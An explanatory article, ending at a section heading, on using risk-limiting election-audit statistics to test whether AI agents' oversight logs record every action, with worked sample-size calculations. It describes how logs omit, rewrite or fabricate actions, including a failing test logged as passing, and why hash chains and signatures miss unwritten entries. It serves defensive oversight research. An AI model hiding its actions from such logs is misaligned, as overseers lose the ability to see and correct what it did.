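# Sampling audits for checking that AI oversight logs are complete

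## What a complete AI log is and how election audits work

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code, changing files or making payments. An oversight log records these actions so that people or other software can later check what the agent did. A log is complete if it has an entry for every action within its scope. Completeness is hard to test because an incomplete log can look exactly like a complete one.

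Election officials face a similar problem. Machines count most votes, and a hand recount after every election costs too much, but officials still want evidence that the machine count produced the right winner. Statisticians developed the risk-limiting audit for this purpose. Officials inspect a random sample of paper ballots, and they stop only when the sample gives strong evidence for the reported result or when they have counted every ballot by hand. The MIT Election Lab traces the idea to acceptance sampling, a quality control method used in munitions factories during the Second World War. *Risk-Limiting Audits*, Fryklund's Carter Center guide for election observers, dates the first statewide use to Colorado in 2017. An auditor could check an AI log for missing actions in much the same way, but would need to draw the sample from a source other than the log.

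### Who writes the log and what counts as an action

An agent's model acts on the outside world through a harness, the software that runs the agent. The harness passes on the model's tool calls, returns the results, and usually writes the log too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the same software wrote. A language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A second model, from another vendor, also found no framework that passed.

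Before testing whether a log is complete, an auditor has to decide what it should contain. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, defines an action as a tool call that changes the environment's state or sends data out. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, use a wider list of "policy-relevant actions", which includes database queries, approvals and the delegation of work to another agent. Theodoro's definition excludes reading a patient's file, which might be the action a hospital cares about most.

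One fault that Dai and colleagues found is a borderline case. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model puts three calls in a single reply, SWE-agent rejects them all and tells the model to send just one. The saved log records neither the rejected calls nor the rejection. Under the narrow definition, no action is missing because no tool ran, but someone investigating what the model tried to do would consider the log incomplete.

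Actions can also be hard to count. Theodoro gave agents a batch tool, which runs a script of many operations in a single call. If the log records the script's text as one entry, it will have far fewer entries than actions, and the auditor must decide beforehand whether to count the script as one unit or count each operation in it.

### Omissions, rewrites and fabrications

A log can be wrong in three ways, which Dai and colleagues call omission, rewrite and fabrication. An omission leaves out an action that happened. A rewrite changes an entry, for example to show a failing test as passing. A fabrication records something that never happened.

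Logs can omit records without anyone intending it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites a language model gateway whose first audit queue silently lost data in production. It also describes OPA, a common program for enforcing access policies, which holds its decision logs in memory until upload and drops the oldest events when the buffer fills.

Engineers have good tools for protecting log entries from later changes. A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since the harness wrote them, and Nian and colleagues grade the protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In a hash chain, each entry carries a digest of the one before it, so a later edit breaks every link that follows. Deleting an old entry also breaks the chain, at least if an outside party holds a checkpoint that stops the operator from rebuilding it. But as Theodoro points out, an entry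 that was never written leaves no gap. If the harness skips an action after entry 5,000, the next action becomes entry 5,001 and the chain still verifies. Even a signed log can therefore be missing many of the agent's actions.

For omissions Nian and colleagues define a separate measure, the Action Coverage Rate:

Action Coverage Rate = (relevant actions with at least one field in the log) ÷ (all relevant actions)

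If no relevant action took place, the rate is 1 by convention. The measure is lenient, because an entry counts as full coverage of an action even if it records only that the agent called a database, without the query or the answer. A companion measure, Record Fidelity, is the average share of the necessary fields that survive for the actions the log covers. A log can score 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity, in which case an auditor would struggle to match its entries to anything.

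The coverage rate can't be calculated from the log alone. The log gives the number of actions recorded, but the total number of actions the agent took has to come from another source. A log with entries for 39,800 actions has a coverage rate of 1 if the agent took 39,800 actions and 0.995 if it took 40,000, and an auditor can't tell from the entries which is the case.

### Why the test has to start outside the log

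Suppose an auditor draws entries at random from the log and checks that each one corresponds to a real action. This can find fabricated entries, but it cannot find omitted actions, because they have no entries to draw. That remains true even if the auditor checks every entry in the log.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that a log alone cannot show whether it is complete. Suppose that in two possible histories of the same month, the agent sent emails *a* and *b* with proper approval, and the log records them. In the second history, the agent also sent email *c* without approval, and the log omits it. The logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict on both histories. Accepting the log as complete would be wrong for the second history, and rejecting it would be wrong for the first, so the only sound verdict is that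 its completeness is undecidable. Signing the log doesn't help, since the signatures would verify in both histories.

Financial auditors have long worked this way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US listed companies, and its *AS 2315* warns that sampling recorded items will not detect omitted ones. To check whether a company has left sales out of its books, an auditor starts with shipping documents and looks for each shipment among the recorded sales. To find unrecorded purchases, the auditor can start from later cash payments and trace them back to the recorded debts. International standards distinguish occurrence, which is whether the recorded events happened, from completeness, which is whether every event was recorded. Zhao borrows both terms.

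For an AI agent, the place of shipping documents has to be taken by an independent record, written by a party that the agent and its operating team do not control. The usual example is a mail gateway through which all outgoing email must pass. In a teaching case Zhao constructs, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the same account. An auditor who looks up each log entry in the gateway's records finds all three and misses the unlogged email, which is found by looking up each gateway record in the log.

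That fourth email is still only a suspected omission. The log may have dropped its entry, the agent may have sent it by a route that the log does not cover, or a person may have used the same account. Someone needs to investigate each unmatched item. Reconciliation means matching the two records entry by entry in both directions. Items missing from the log are suspected omissions, and log entries with no match in the other record are suspected fabrications.

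### How a risk-limiting audit works

Before anyone draws a ballot, officials keep the paper ballots under seal and document who handled them, because they will judge the machines against the paper. Lindeman and Stark (2012) write in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* that without convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots, the audit "might be mere theater". Fryklund gives the example of Afghanistan's 2009 presidential election, after which a United Nations team opened ballot boxes in Kandahar and found thousands of ballots marked for the incumbent in identical handwriting. The reported totals matched the ballots in the boxes, so an audit comparing the two would have approved the totals.

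Officials then draw up a ballot manifest, a list of the containers and the number of ballots in each. The manifest can be used to locate any ballot by number. In an example from Lindeman and Stark, three batches contain 230, 312 and 280 ballots, so ballot number 254 is the 24th in the second batch.

The ballots have to be selected at random, and observers have to be able to see that they are. Customarily, twenty people take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a 20-digit number, called the seed, so nobody can know beforehand which ballots will be selected. A published algorithm then uses the seed to generate the numbers of the ballots to pull, and anyone who knows the seed can repeat the calculation.

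In a ballot-comparison audit, auditors read each selected ballot by eye and compare their reading with the cast vote record, which is the machine's record of how it read that ballot. If the machines cannot export these records, officials can run a ballot-polling audit, which uses only the vote shares in the sample and needs far more ballots. For a winner with 52% of the vote and a risk limit of 10%, Lindeman and Stark expect a ballot-polling audit to need 3,860 ballots. Their comparison rule would need about 120 in a two-way race if the machines made no errors.

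Auditors decide when to stop by comparing the errors in the sample with the margin of victory. With a margin of 5% of the ballots cast, the comparison audit can stop after 96 ballots if every one matches. One one-vote error in the winner's favour raises the requirement to 124, and a ballot that the machine counted for the winner but that shows a vote for the loser adds 140. If errors keep turning up, the auditors check more ballots until they have counted them all by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result.

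Merced County, California, used the method on its November 2011 election. The closer of the two audited contests, for mayor, had a margin of 192 votes on 7,120 ballots, or 2.7%. The county's machines could not report how they had read individual ballots, so a doctoral student used his own software to read digital images of all of them. His readings were posted online before the draw so that any later change could be detected. Four people each supplied two digits of the seed for the draw. The rule required at least 178 ballots, but the auditors drew 198 to allow for a small error in each direction. All 198 matched the student's readings, and the audit stopped.

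The risk limit in Merced was 10%. A risk limit is the largest chance that an audit will end without a full hand count if the reported outcome is wrong for any reason, such as a bug, a misconfigured scanner or fraud. Officials set the limit in advance, and recent American audits have used limits of about 4% to 10%.

People often mistake the risk limit for the probability that the result is wrong. The California Secretary of State makes this mistake in telling voters that an audit at a 5% limit must confirm that the results are "95% likely to be accurate". Suppose 1,000 reported results go through audits with a 5% risk limit. If 100 of them are wrong, the audits will on average confirm at most 5 of those, along with the 900 correct ones, so up to about half a percent of the confirmed results are wrong. If 900 are wrong, the audits may confirm as many as 45 of those along with the 100 correct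 ones, so up to nearly a third of the confirmed results are wrong. The risk limit is the same in both cases because it measures how well the audit catches wrong results. The chance that a particular confirmed result is wrong also depends on how common wrong results were before the audit.

### From ballots to actions

The parts of the election audit map onto a log audit as follows.

| Election audit | Log audit | Role |
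|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Action | The unit that the auditor draws at random |
| Cast vote record | Log entry | The entry under test |
| Ballot manifest | Action list | The list from which the sample comes |
| Margin | Tolerance | The amount of error that would change the verdict |
| Full hand count | Full reconciliation | The last resort if the evidence stays weak |

Election audits are a good but imperfect model for auditing AI logs. An auditor can examine a paper ballot after the vote, but an action is over once it has happened, so the auditor has to rely on an independent record of it, and that record has to be right. The firm also has to hand over a fixed copy of its log before the sample is drawn, just as the Merced readings were fixed beforehand. Otherwise, someone could fill gaps that the sample would expose.

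Margin and tolerance correspond less closely, because the votes determine the margin, while someone has to choose the tolerance, the share of omitted actions at which the log should fail. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on what coverage rate is good enough and expect the answer to vary with the deployment. Financial auditors make a comparable judgement when they set a "tolerable misstatement" for an account. They also examine some items individually instead of sampling them, where a single error would be serious enough on its own. The same caution applies to agents, because a log could stay within a tolerance of a few hundred missing emails and still omit a payment that emptied an account.

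No one appears to have published a full risk-limiting audit of an AI agent's log, though several of the parts exist. Panda (2026), in *GateAudit*, uses risk-limiting methods to certify which of several agents scores best on a benchmark without running all of them on every task. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies the method to company accounts, using an AI system's predictions to decide which transactions a person should check. Its guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but it samples only transactions already on the company's list, so it tests their values and would miss any that nobody entered. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates how many randomly chosen pieces of research work auditors must examine to have a given chance of catching at least one failure. Zhao comes closest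 on evidence, with a rule for testing the claim that every external action is in the log, but does not cover sampling.

In a hypothetical case, a firm's agent takes 40,000 outward actions in a month, and a gateway run by another team lists all of them. The gateway's list and the agent's log share no identifier. If they did, a computer could quickly match every action and no sample would be needed. Instead, a person has to compare times, recipients and contents, which takes five minutes per action. The auditor sets the tolerance at 200 omissions, or 0.5% of the total, so the log should fail if its Action Coverage Rate is 0.995 or lower. The risk limit is 5%, which means that a log with 200 or more omissions must have at most a 5% chance of passing. To find every omission, a person would have to look in the log for each action on the gateway's list. This would take 200,000 minutes, or about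 3,333 hours, which is 83 working weeks for one person.

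## How many actions an auditor must check

If the gateway and the log give each action the same identifier, the auditor should match every action instead of sampling. Election officials sample because people have to read the paper, but both records here are computer files. Software can compare two lists of 40,000 items in under a second, and a full comparison has no sampling error. The auditor also doesn't need an estimate if one trusted counter numbers every action as it happens, because the counter's last number is the total, as Theodoro notes.

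Even when every sampled action matches a log entry, entries may be missing if several actions share an identifier. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, study audits that draw a paper ballot at random, read the identifier printed on it and look up the machine's record under that identifier. If several ballots carry the same identifier, they can all lead to one record, so every check succeeds even though most of those ballots have no record of their own. The same can happen with an AI log. If an agent sends an email twice under one request number and the log has a single entry, both emails match that entry and the auditor misses the omission. The matching software should therefore pair each log entry with at most one action and report any action left over.

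### Where full matching stays expensive

In the systems Theodoro studies, several processes take actions and share no numbering, so the auditor has to match records by what each action did, which introduces errors. When Theodoro estimated the number of actions by matching records with exact identifiers, the estimate's interval contained the true number 94.8% of the time in one setting and 94.6% in another. Matching by content lowered these figures to 89.3% and 40.1%.

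A language model could compare times, recipients and contents for all 40,000 actions at far less cost than a person, and a sensible auditor would probably use one. But the auditor would need to know how often the model matches an unlogged email to the log entry for a similar one. A person has to check a random sample to measure that, so the auditor still has to choose a sample size.

Other checks are slow even with shared identifiers, because someone else holds the evidence or it is hard to access. To confirm a payment, the auditor may have to write to the bank or the recipient and wait for an answer. If an agent handles medical files, a person may have to read a patient's file to see what the agent changed, so each check takes time and reduces the patient's privacy. For a coding agent, an analyst may have to restore a saved disk image and look for changed files with no matching log entry.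 In the running example, matching all 40,000 actions by hand takes about 3,333 hours, while 598 checks take about 50.

### The sample size if no omission turns up

The figure of 598 comes from a simple rule, which is to pass the log if a random sample contains no omissions. Suppose the log omits exactly 0.5% of the actions, the smallest share at which it should fail. One random draw then has a 0.995 chance of landing on a logged action. If the draws are independent, meaning that the same action can come up twice, the chance that *n* draws all land on logged actions is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor needs this to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

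n = ln(risk limit) ÷ ln(1 − tolerance) = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) = 597.6

which rounds up to 598. A log that omits more than 0.5% has an even smaller chance of passing. Fuller and colleagues use the same reasoning to check whether reported batch sizes are accurate, with the slightly more cautious formula ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ tolerance, which gives 600 here. For a 5% risk limit, a good rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the tolerance.

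The risk limit has much less effect on the sample size than the tolerance does. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% raises the sample from 598 to 919 actions, an increase of about half. Lowering the tolerance from 0.5% to 0.1% makes the sample about five times as large.

In practice an auditor would not check the same action twice. If the list has *N* actions and *M* of them are missing from the log, the chance that *n* different draws miss all the omissions is

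(N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

A close approximation for the sample size is

n ≈ (1 − risk limit^(1/M)) × (N − (M − 1)/2)

With 40,000 actions and 200 omissions, this gives 594 checks. The reduction is tiny because the sample is a small part of the list. For the same reason, the sample barely grows with the number of actions. If an agent took 4 million actions in a month, the auditor would still need to check only 598 of them at a tolerance of 0.5%. Sampling helps least with small logs. If the agent took 1,000 actions and the log should fail at 5 omissions, the auditor would have to check 450 of them.

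The sample grows quickly as the omissions become rarer. The table assumes 40,000 actions, five minutes per check and no repeated draws.

| Omissions in the log | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Hours | Chance that 594 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (1%) | 297 | 25 | 99.8% |
| 200 (0.5%) | 594 | 50 | 95% |
| 40 (0.1%) | 2,885 | 240 | 45% |
| 20 (0.05%) | 5,564 | 464 | 26% |
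| 1 | 38,000 | 3,167 | 1.5% |

A clean sample of 594 is therefore good evidence that the log has fewer than 200 omissions, but almost no evidence that the log is complete. If a single unlogged action could do serious damage, the auditor has to check every action of that kind, and sampling can cover the rest.

### Continuing after an omission

The zero-omission rule also rejects many good logs. Suppose the log omits 40 of the 40,000 actions, a fifth of the number at which it should fail. As the table shows, a sample of 594 has a 45% chance of including at least one of the omitted actions. If it does, the log doesn't pass, even though it is probably acceptable.

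Deciding to check more actions only after finding an omission breaks the risk limit. An auditor who plans from the start to allow one omission needs 947 checks to keep the risk at 5%. Suppose instead that the auditor plans 598 checks and allows no omissions, finds exactly one, and only then decides to continue to 947. A log with 0.5% omissions can now pass in two ways. It has a 5.0% chance of showing no omissions in the first 598 checks and a 2.6% chance of showing one there and none afterwards, so the real risk is 7.6%.

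A sequential test avoids this problem by keeping a running score that the auditor can look at after every check. It needs one more number, which is the omission rate the auditor expects in a good log. Take 0.1%. The score starts at 1, and after each check the auditor multiplies it by the probability of the result at the expected rate, divided by its probability at the tolerance:

- for a match, 0.999 ÷ 0.995, or about 1.004
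- for an omission, 0.001 ÷ 0.005, or 0.2

The log passes when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05. If every action matches, this takes 747 checks. Each omission divides the score by five, so the audit takes 1,149 checks with one omission and 1,551 with two. If the log omits 0.1% of actions, the audit takes about 1,250 checks on average, or 104 hours.

On a perfect log, the sequential test requires 149 more checks than the zero-omission rule. But with the sequential test, finding an omission doesn't end the audit, and the auditor doesn't have to decide beforehand how many omissions to allow.

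The proof that the risk limit holds is short. Let *p* be the true share of omitted actions in a log that should fail, so *p* is at least 0.005. For independent draws, the average factor by which one check multiplies the score is

(1 − p) × 0.999/0.995 + p × 0.2

At *p* = 0.005, this is 0.999 + 0.001 = 1. At any higher *p*, it is less than 1. So for a log that should fail, the score does not grow on average, and since it starts at 1, its average stays at 1 or below no matter when the auditor stops. If the score had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, an auditor who stopped as soon as it did would have an average score above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The chance of passing a log that should fail is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor looks at the score. This is a case of Ville's inequality.

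### How the election methods handle the same problem

This test is a simple case of existing methods for auditing elections. Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, showed that auditors can reduce many kinds of election to one statistical question. In this method, SHANGRLA, auditors give each ballot a number and test whether the average over all ballots is greater than one half by trying to reject the hypothesis that it is one half or less.

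Stark's rule for supermajority elections applies directly to a log audit. If a candidate needs more than a fraction *f* of the valid votes, a vote for the candidate scores 1/(2f) and a vote for anyone else scores 0. A logged action can count as a vote for the candidate and an omitted action as a vote against, with *f* set at 0.995. Each logged action then scores 1/1.99, or about 0.5025. If the log omits 200 of 40,000 actions, the 39,800 logged actions score 20,000 in total, and the average over all 40,000 is exactly one half. The average is greater than one half if and only if the log omits fewer than 200 actions, which is the claim the auditor wants to test.

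Once the claim is in this form, the auditor can use any valid test for the average of a list. Stark's *ALPHA* (2022) gives one that uses a running product and Ville's inequality, as in the proof above. This test reduces to the rule with factors 0.999/0.995 and 0.2 when every item either matches or doesn't and the expected rate stays fixed. *ALPHA* also handles two practical complications.

When an auditor samples without repeats, each check changes the omission rate among the remaining actions. If the auditor has checked 500 of 40,000 actions and found one omission, a log with exactly 200 omissions would have 199 left among the other 39,500 actions. The auditor uses this updated rate instead of 0.5% for the next check. With this adjustment, an audit that finds no omissions ends after 739 checks instead of 747.

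The method in *ALPHA* can also estimate the expected rate from the ballots already examined. A fixed guess works badly if it is far from the true rate. With a guess of 0.1%, the score tends to shrink if the true omission rate is above about 0.25%, or 100 actions, so a log with 120 omissions would probably never pass, even though it is within the tolerance of 200. A better guess helps, but such logs still take many checks. If the guess and the true rate are both 0.3%, the audit takes about 6,400 checks on average when draws can repeat.

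At the opposite extreme, the auditor expects no omissions. Each match then multiplies the score by 1/0.995, and the score passes 20 at the 598th check, as in the zero-omission rule. A single omission multiplies the score by zero, and later matches cannot raise it again. Stark has the same problem in one of the SHANGRLA tests, where a single ballot that scores 0 keeps the product at zero, and solves it by adding a small positive constant to every value and correcting for it afterwards.

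### Mistakes in the check itself

So far, the calculation assumes that whoever checks an action always notices if it is missing from the log. A tired checker might accept an entry for a similar email sent a minute earlier. If the checker misses one omission in ten, a random draw reveals an omission with probability 0.5% × 0.9 = 0.45%, and the sample size becomes

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.005 × 0.9) = 664.2

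or 665 checks, which adds about five and a half hours of work. A checker who missed half the omissions would need 1,197. The sequential test needs the same correction. With 0.45% in place of 0.5%, and the expected rate of visible omissions still at 0.1%, it takes 854 clean checks instead of 747.

This correction works only if the auditor knows the miss rate, or a safe upper limit for it, and the checker is about equally likely to miss any omission. If the checker always misses a certain kind of omission, such as the second of two identical emails, a larger sample won't help detect it. An auditor could measure the miss rate by removing known entries from a copy of the log and counting how many of the removals the checker misses. Zhao proposes a similar test for audit methods, in which researchers start with complete records, delete some of them, and count how often the method reaches the right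 verdict.

If the checker overlooks a real entry and records an omission, the mistake wastes time but doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only makes the log harder to pass. In *MERGE*, a design for overseas military voting, Adida, Caron and colleagues (2024) call an audit monotonic if making a sampled ballot look worse can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. They say all the risk-limiting methods in general use have this property. The sequential test here has it too, because an omission always lowers the score. An auditor who can't tell whether an action has an entry can therefore safely count it as omitted.

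### Why matching individual actions saves so much work

The log audit resembles a ballot-comparison audit, which needs far fewer ballots than a ballot-polling audit. According to Fuller and colleagues, the sample size generally grows with 1 divided by the square of the margin in a polling audit, but only with 1 divided by the margin in a comparison audit.

The difference comes from how much the results vary when nothing is wrong. In a close race, almost half the ballots show a vote for the loser even if the count is perfect, so an auditor who polls ballots has to detect a small lead despite a lot of random variation. Halving that variation takes four times as many ballots. In a comparison audit of an accurate count, nearly every ballot matches its record. The auditor only needs a sample large enough that it would very probably contain some mismatches if the result were wrong. Halving the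 margin roughly doubles the sample size needed.

In simulations with a 5% risk limit, Fuller and colleagues found that polling audits needed about 89,000 ballots at a 1% margin and 355,000 at 0.5%, while comparison audits needed 1,020 and 2,537. The comparison figure more than doubled when the margin halved, probably because the simulations included a few machine errors, which matter more as the margin shrinks.

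An auditor of an AI log would face something like the polling problem if they could only compare totals. Suppose half of the agent's actions in the log are emails, and the auditor samples the gateway's list to check whether the share is the same there. Estimating that share to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence would take about 19,600 of the 40,000 actions. Even if the shares matched, the log might not be complete, because it could be missing emails and other actions in equal proportion.

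If the auditor can compare only whole batches, the number of actions to check depends on the batch size. Georgia audited its 2024 presidential contest this way, and Fuller and colleagues report that officials examined 753,651 ballots for a margin of 2.2%. The same problem would arise if a gateway stored only hourly totals. If a total disagreed with the log, the auditor would know that something was missing from that hour but not which action, and an omission and a fabrication in the same hour would cancel out. The small samples calculated above are possible only if the gateway keeps a separate record of each action, with enough detail to find its log entry.

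### Choosing the tolerance

A log audit has no margin of victory to set the tolerance, so someone has to choose it, and the choice largely determines how much work the audit takes. One approach is to start from the budget. A hundred hours is enough for 1,200 checks, and if all of them match, the auditor can reject an omission rate of 0.25% (about 100 missing actions) or more at the 5% risk limit. But a tolerance chosen this way reflects only how much the firm can check, and 100 missing actions might be harmless for one agent and disastrous for another.

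It makes more sense to start with the log's purpose. If a firm uses the log to estimate how often the agent makes routine mistakes, omitting 200 of 40,000 actions will usually barely change the estimate, unless the omissions are concentrated among the mistakes. If investigators use it to reconstruct individual payments, even a few omissions could matter. The firm can then compare the cost of checking with the harm that an undetected gap of a given size might cause. If adequate checking is too expensive, the firm should say openly that it has accepted a weaker test.

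The auditor has to fix the tolerance before seeing the sample. Otherwise, someone could make a log that fails at 0.5% pass by raising the tolerance to 1%. Alternatively, the auditor can publish an upper limit on the omission rate and let readers apply their own tolerances. *RiLACS* (2021) provides a way to do this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that the auditor can update after every draw without losing the stated confidence. A reader with a 0.5% tolerance could then check whether the whole interval lies below 0.5%.

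A tolerance must also be set in a unit that limits how much any one error can add. Stark explains that a limit on the error per ballot is essential, because otherwise one extreme value could make the result wrong, and ruling that out would take a prohibitively large sample. A count of omissions meets this condition because each omission adds exactly 1, but the total value of unlogged payments might not. If the tolerance were $10,000 and one payment could be for $1 million, a single omission could exceed the tolerance, and a random sample would probably miss it.

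A firm that wants different tolerances for payments and emails doesn't need a stricter risk limit for each, provided that the log passes only if it passes every test. If the payment records are bad, the log has at most a 5% chance of passing the payment test at a 5% risk limit, and adding an email test can't raise that chance. Stark uses this argument for elections with several contests. Each category still needs a large enough sample of its own.

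### When the sample does not settle the question

If the score never reaches 20, the auditor can keep checking until the sample includes every action on the list. Election audits have the same last resort, a full hand count. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) points out that auditors may begin one at any time, because anything that makes a full count more likely cannot increase the risk.

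Switching early to a full count can make sense for paper ballots because finding individual ballots is slow. Fuller and colleagues allow 35 seconds to pull a ballot and 25 seconds to read one contest on it, and a full count avoids most of the searching. A full check of a log may not save any time per action. If matching takes five minutes per action either way, checking 15% of the actions takes 500 hours and checking all of them takes 3,333, so it is worth sampling for longer before switching.

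A more serious difference is that a full reconciliation might not give an answer. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) treats a risk-limiting audit as certain to confirm a correct result eventually, because it assumes that a full manual count finds the true winner. That is reasonable if officials have kept all the ballots. The evidence of an agent's actions may disappear much sooner, for instance if the gateway deletes message contents after 30 days or a supplier wipes the agent's virtual machine.

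Sometimes the evidence never existed. *No Decision Without a Record* examines software that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead. If this software approves a call but loses the record of the approval, the action runs without leaving evidence in its records. Several published designs allow this, since they write records after the decision or let actions continue when logging fails. The paper adds that records are hardest to keep complete when a system is under stress, so the gaps may fall in the periods an investigator most wants to examine.

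If election auditors draw a ballot that they cannot find, they score it as though it showed the vote most damaging to the reported result. Stark gives a proof that this preserves the risk limit. In Adida and colleagues' design, a voter overseas sends an electronic vote immediately and mails a paper copy for the audit, and any copy that fails to arrive in time counts as the worst case. Adida and colleagues acknowledge that many late envelopes could force an otherwise unnecessary full recount.

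The log auditor can apply the same rule by counting a sampled action as omitted if the evidence needed to match it has been lost. This protects against passing a bad log, but it can also make it impossible for a complete log to pass. If the evidence has been lost for 1% of the 40,000 actions, the rule counts 400 omissions, twice the number at which the log should fail. A full reconciliation would take 3,333 hours and still leave those 400 actions unresolved. Zhao treats a claim as auditable only if the auditor can obtain the records, and allows "undecidable" as a verdict. That verdict would be accurate here, because the log might be complete but nobody could show that it was.

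A full reconciliation also repairs less than a hand count. Officials can replace a wrong election result with the hand-counted one. The log auditor can add a missing email to the log, but the gateway may show only that the agent sent it, not the instruction that led to it or the approval it was supposed to have. The firm should therefore keep the evidence for all 40,000 actions until the audit is over, even though the auditor may need to check only a few hundred.

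## The list from which the sample is drawn

The sample sizes above assume that the gateway lists every action the agent took. Suppose the agent took 40,300 actions, and 300 of them appear neither on the gateway's list nor in the log. The log then omits 0.74% of the actions and should fail the audit. But an auditor who draws from the 40,000 listed actions cannot draw any of the other 300, so every check succeeds, even if the auditor checks all 40,000.

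The auditor can find some gaps in the gateway's list by also drawing entries from the log and looking for them in the list. If a log entry records a genuine email that the gateway doesn't list, the list is incomplete. But neither check can detect an action missing from both records.

### How a wrong manifest misleads an election audit

Election auditors depend on the ballot manifest in the same way, and a small error in it can make an audit confirm the wrong winner. Fuller and colleagues give an example with 100 ballots in two batches. One batch holds 49 ballots, all for the reported winner, and the other holds 51, all for the opponent, who actually won. In a ballot-polling audit, the auditors choose a batch with probability proportional to its listed size, then draw a random ballot from it. If the manifest swaps the two sizes, each is wrong by only about 4%, but the reported winner gets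 51% of the votes in the sample on average, and a large enough sample will probably confirm the wrong result.

A ballot-comparison audit can fail too. Suppose the machine has no records for four of the opponent's ballots, and the manifest lists 47 ballots in that batch instead of 51. The reported winner now leads by 49 to 47. The auditors draw from the 96 records, and each record they draw matches its ballot. The sample can't reveal the four missing ballots because, like the agent's 300 unlisted actions, they aren't on the list from which it is drawn.

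Errors about as large as the margin are enough to break the guarantee, and smaller errors use up part of the margin. In a log audit, the tolerance takes the place of the margin, so a list that is missing 200 actions can completely hide a failing log.

Wrong batch sizes do the most harm when batches differ from one another. Fuller and colleagues note that in Connecticut's 2024 presidential vote, 26% of batches had a margin that differed by 30% from the statewide margin. An agent's omissions could also be concentrated in some batches. If the gateway files its records by hour and its index understates the number of actions during an outage, an auditor who relies on the index will draw too few actions from the hours most likely to have gaps.

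### Drawing ballots that may not exist

Auditors can protect the risk limit without a perfect manifest. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) gives a method that needs only an upper bound on the number of ballots. Suppose the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and officials are sure that there are no more than 24,000. The auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000. The number 17,256 might correspond to the 142nd ballot in the 89th container, which turns out to hold only 140. Any number above 22,371 corresponds to no ballot on the manifest.

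Bañuelos and Stark call these missing ballots phantoms. When auditors draw one, they score it as the worst ballot they could have found. In a comparison audit, that is a ballot marked for the loser that the machine counted for the winner. In a polling audit, it is a valid vote for every losing candidate at once, even if the election rules forbid such a ballot.

This keeps the risk limit even if the manifest has the right total but puts some ballots in the wrong containers. For every empty place in one container, another container then holds a ballot that the auditors can never draw. If those extra ballots were moved into the empty places, every ballot would have the correct chance of selection. The auditors don't know what the moved ballots show, but they score each one as the worst case, so the real ballot could not have been worse. The evidence for the reported result is therefore never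 stronger than it would have been with a correct manifest. If the upper bound is too high, some numbers match no ballot anywhere, and scoring those as the worst case only makes the result harder to confirm.

The method depends on an upper bound on the number of ballots cast. The number of registered voters gives a weak bound, and the number of signatures in the poll books gives a better one. In the overseas voting design of Adida and colleagues, officials at each remote voting centre count the completed ballots themselves, because otherwise nobody would know how many had gone missing in the post. Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could help without a reasonable upper bound. If the manifest lists more ballots than people cast, they recommend investigating for fraud instead of applying a statistical correction.

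### The cost of gaps in the gateway's list

The same reasoning works for a log. Suppose the gateway lists 40,000 actions, and another source shows that the agent took at most 40,100. The auditor draws numbers from 1 to 40,100 and counts any number above 40,000 as an omission. If the log omits 200 or more actions, at most 100 of them are also missing from the gateway's list, and the 100 extra numbers stand in for those. At least 200 of the 40,100 numbers therefore count as omissions, and the audit is at least as likely to flag the log as incomplete as it would be with a complete list.

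Even if the log is complete, 100 of the 40,100 numbers count as omissions. A complete log therefore has a 78% chance of failing under the zero-omission rule, which now needs 600 draws. The sequential test would probably pass it eventually, but would take about 3,900 draws on average, even with the best guess for the omission rate.

Deducting the unlisted actions at the start takes less work. The auditor assumes that the log omits all 100 of them, so the log passes only if it omits fewer than 100 of the listed actions. This lowers the tolerance for listed actions from 0.5% to 0.25%. If no check finds an omission, the sample needed doubles from 598 checks to 1,197, which take about 100 hours.

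Bañuelos and Stark consider it unnecessarily conservative to deduct every missing ballot from the margin. But in the log example, deduction needs far fewer checks, because the auditor already knows how the 100 extra numbers will be scored, and drawing them only adds random variation. Fuller and colleagues also got better results in comparison audits when they removed such entries and adjusted the margin. Scoring phantoms as they turn up is still useful for gaps that the auditor can't locate beforehand, such as a listed action whose gateway record is empty.

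If up to 180 actions may be missing from the list, the log must omit fewer than 20 of the listed actions to pass, and the auditor needs 5,564 checks to show that it does. If the upper bound on missing actions is 200 or more (400, for example), the log cannot pass at any sample size, even if it is complete, unless the auditor finds evidence that lowers the bound.

Financial auditors follow a similar rule when documents are missing. Under the PCAOB's standard, they consider whether treating the unexamined items as misstated would change their conclusion, and if it would, they look for other evidence. They should also ask why the documents are missing, since the reason may point to fraud.

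### Testing an exact count with a rough one

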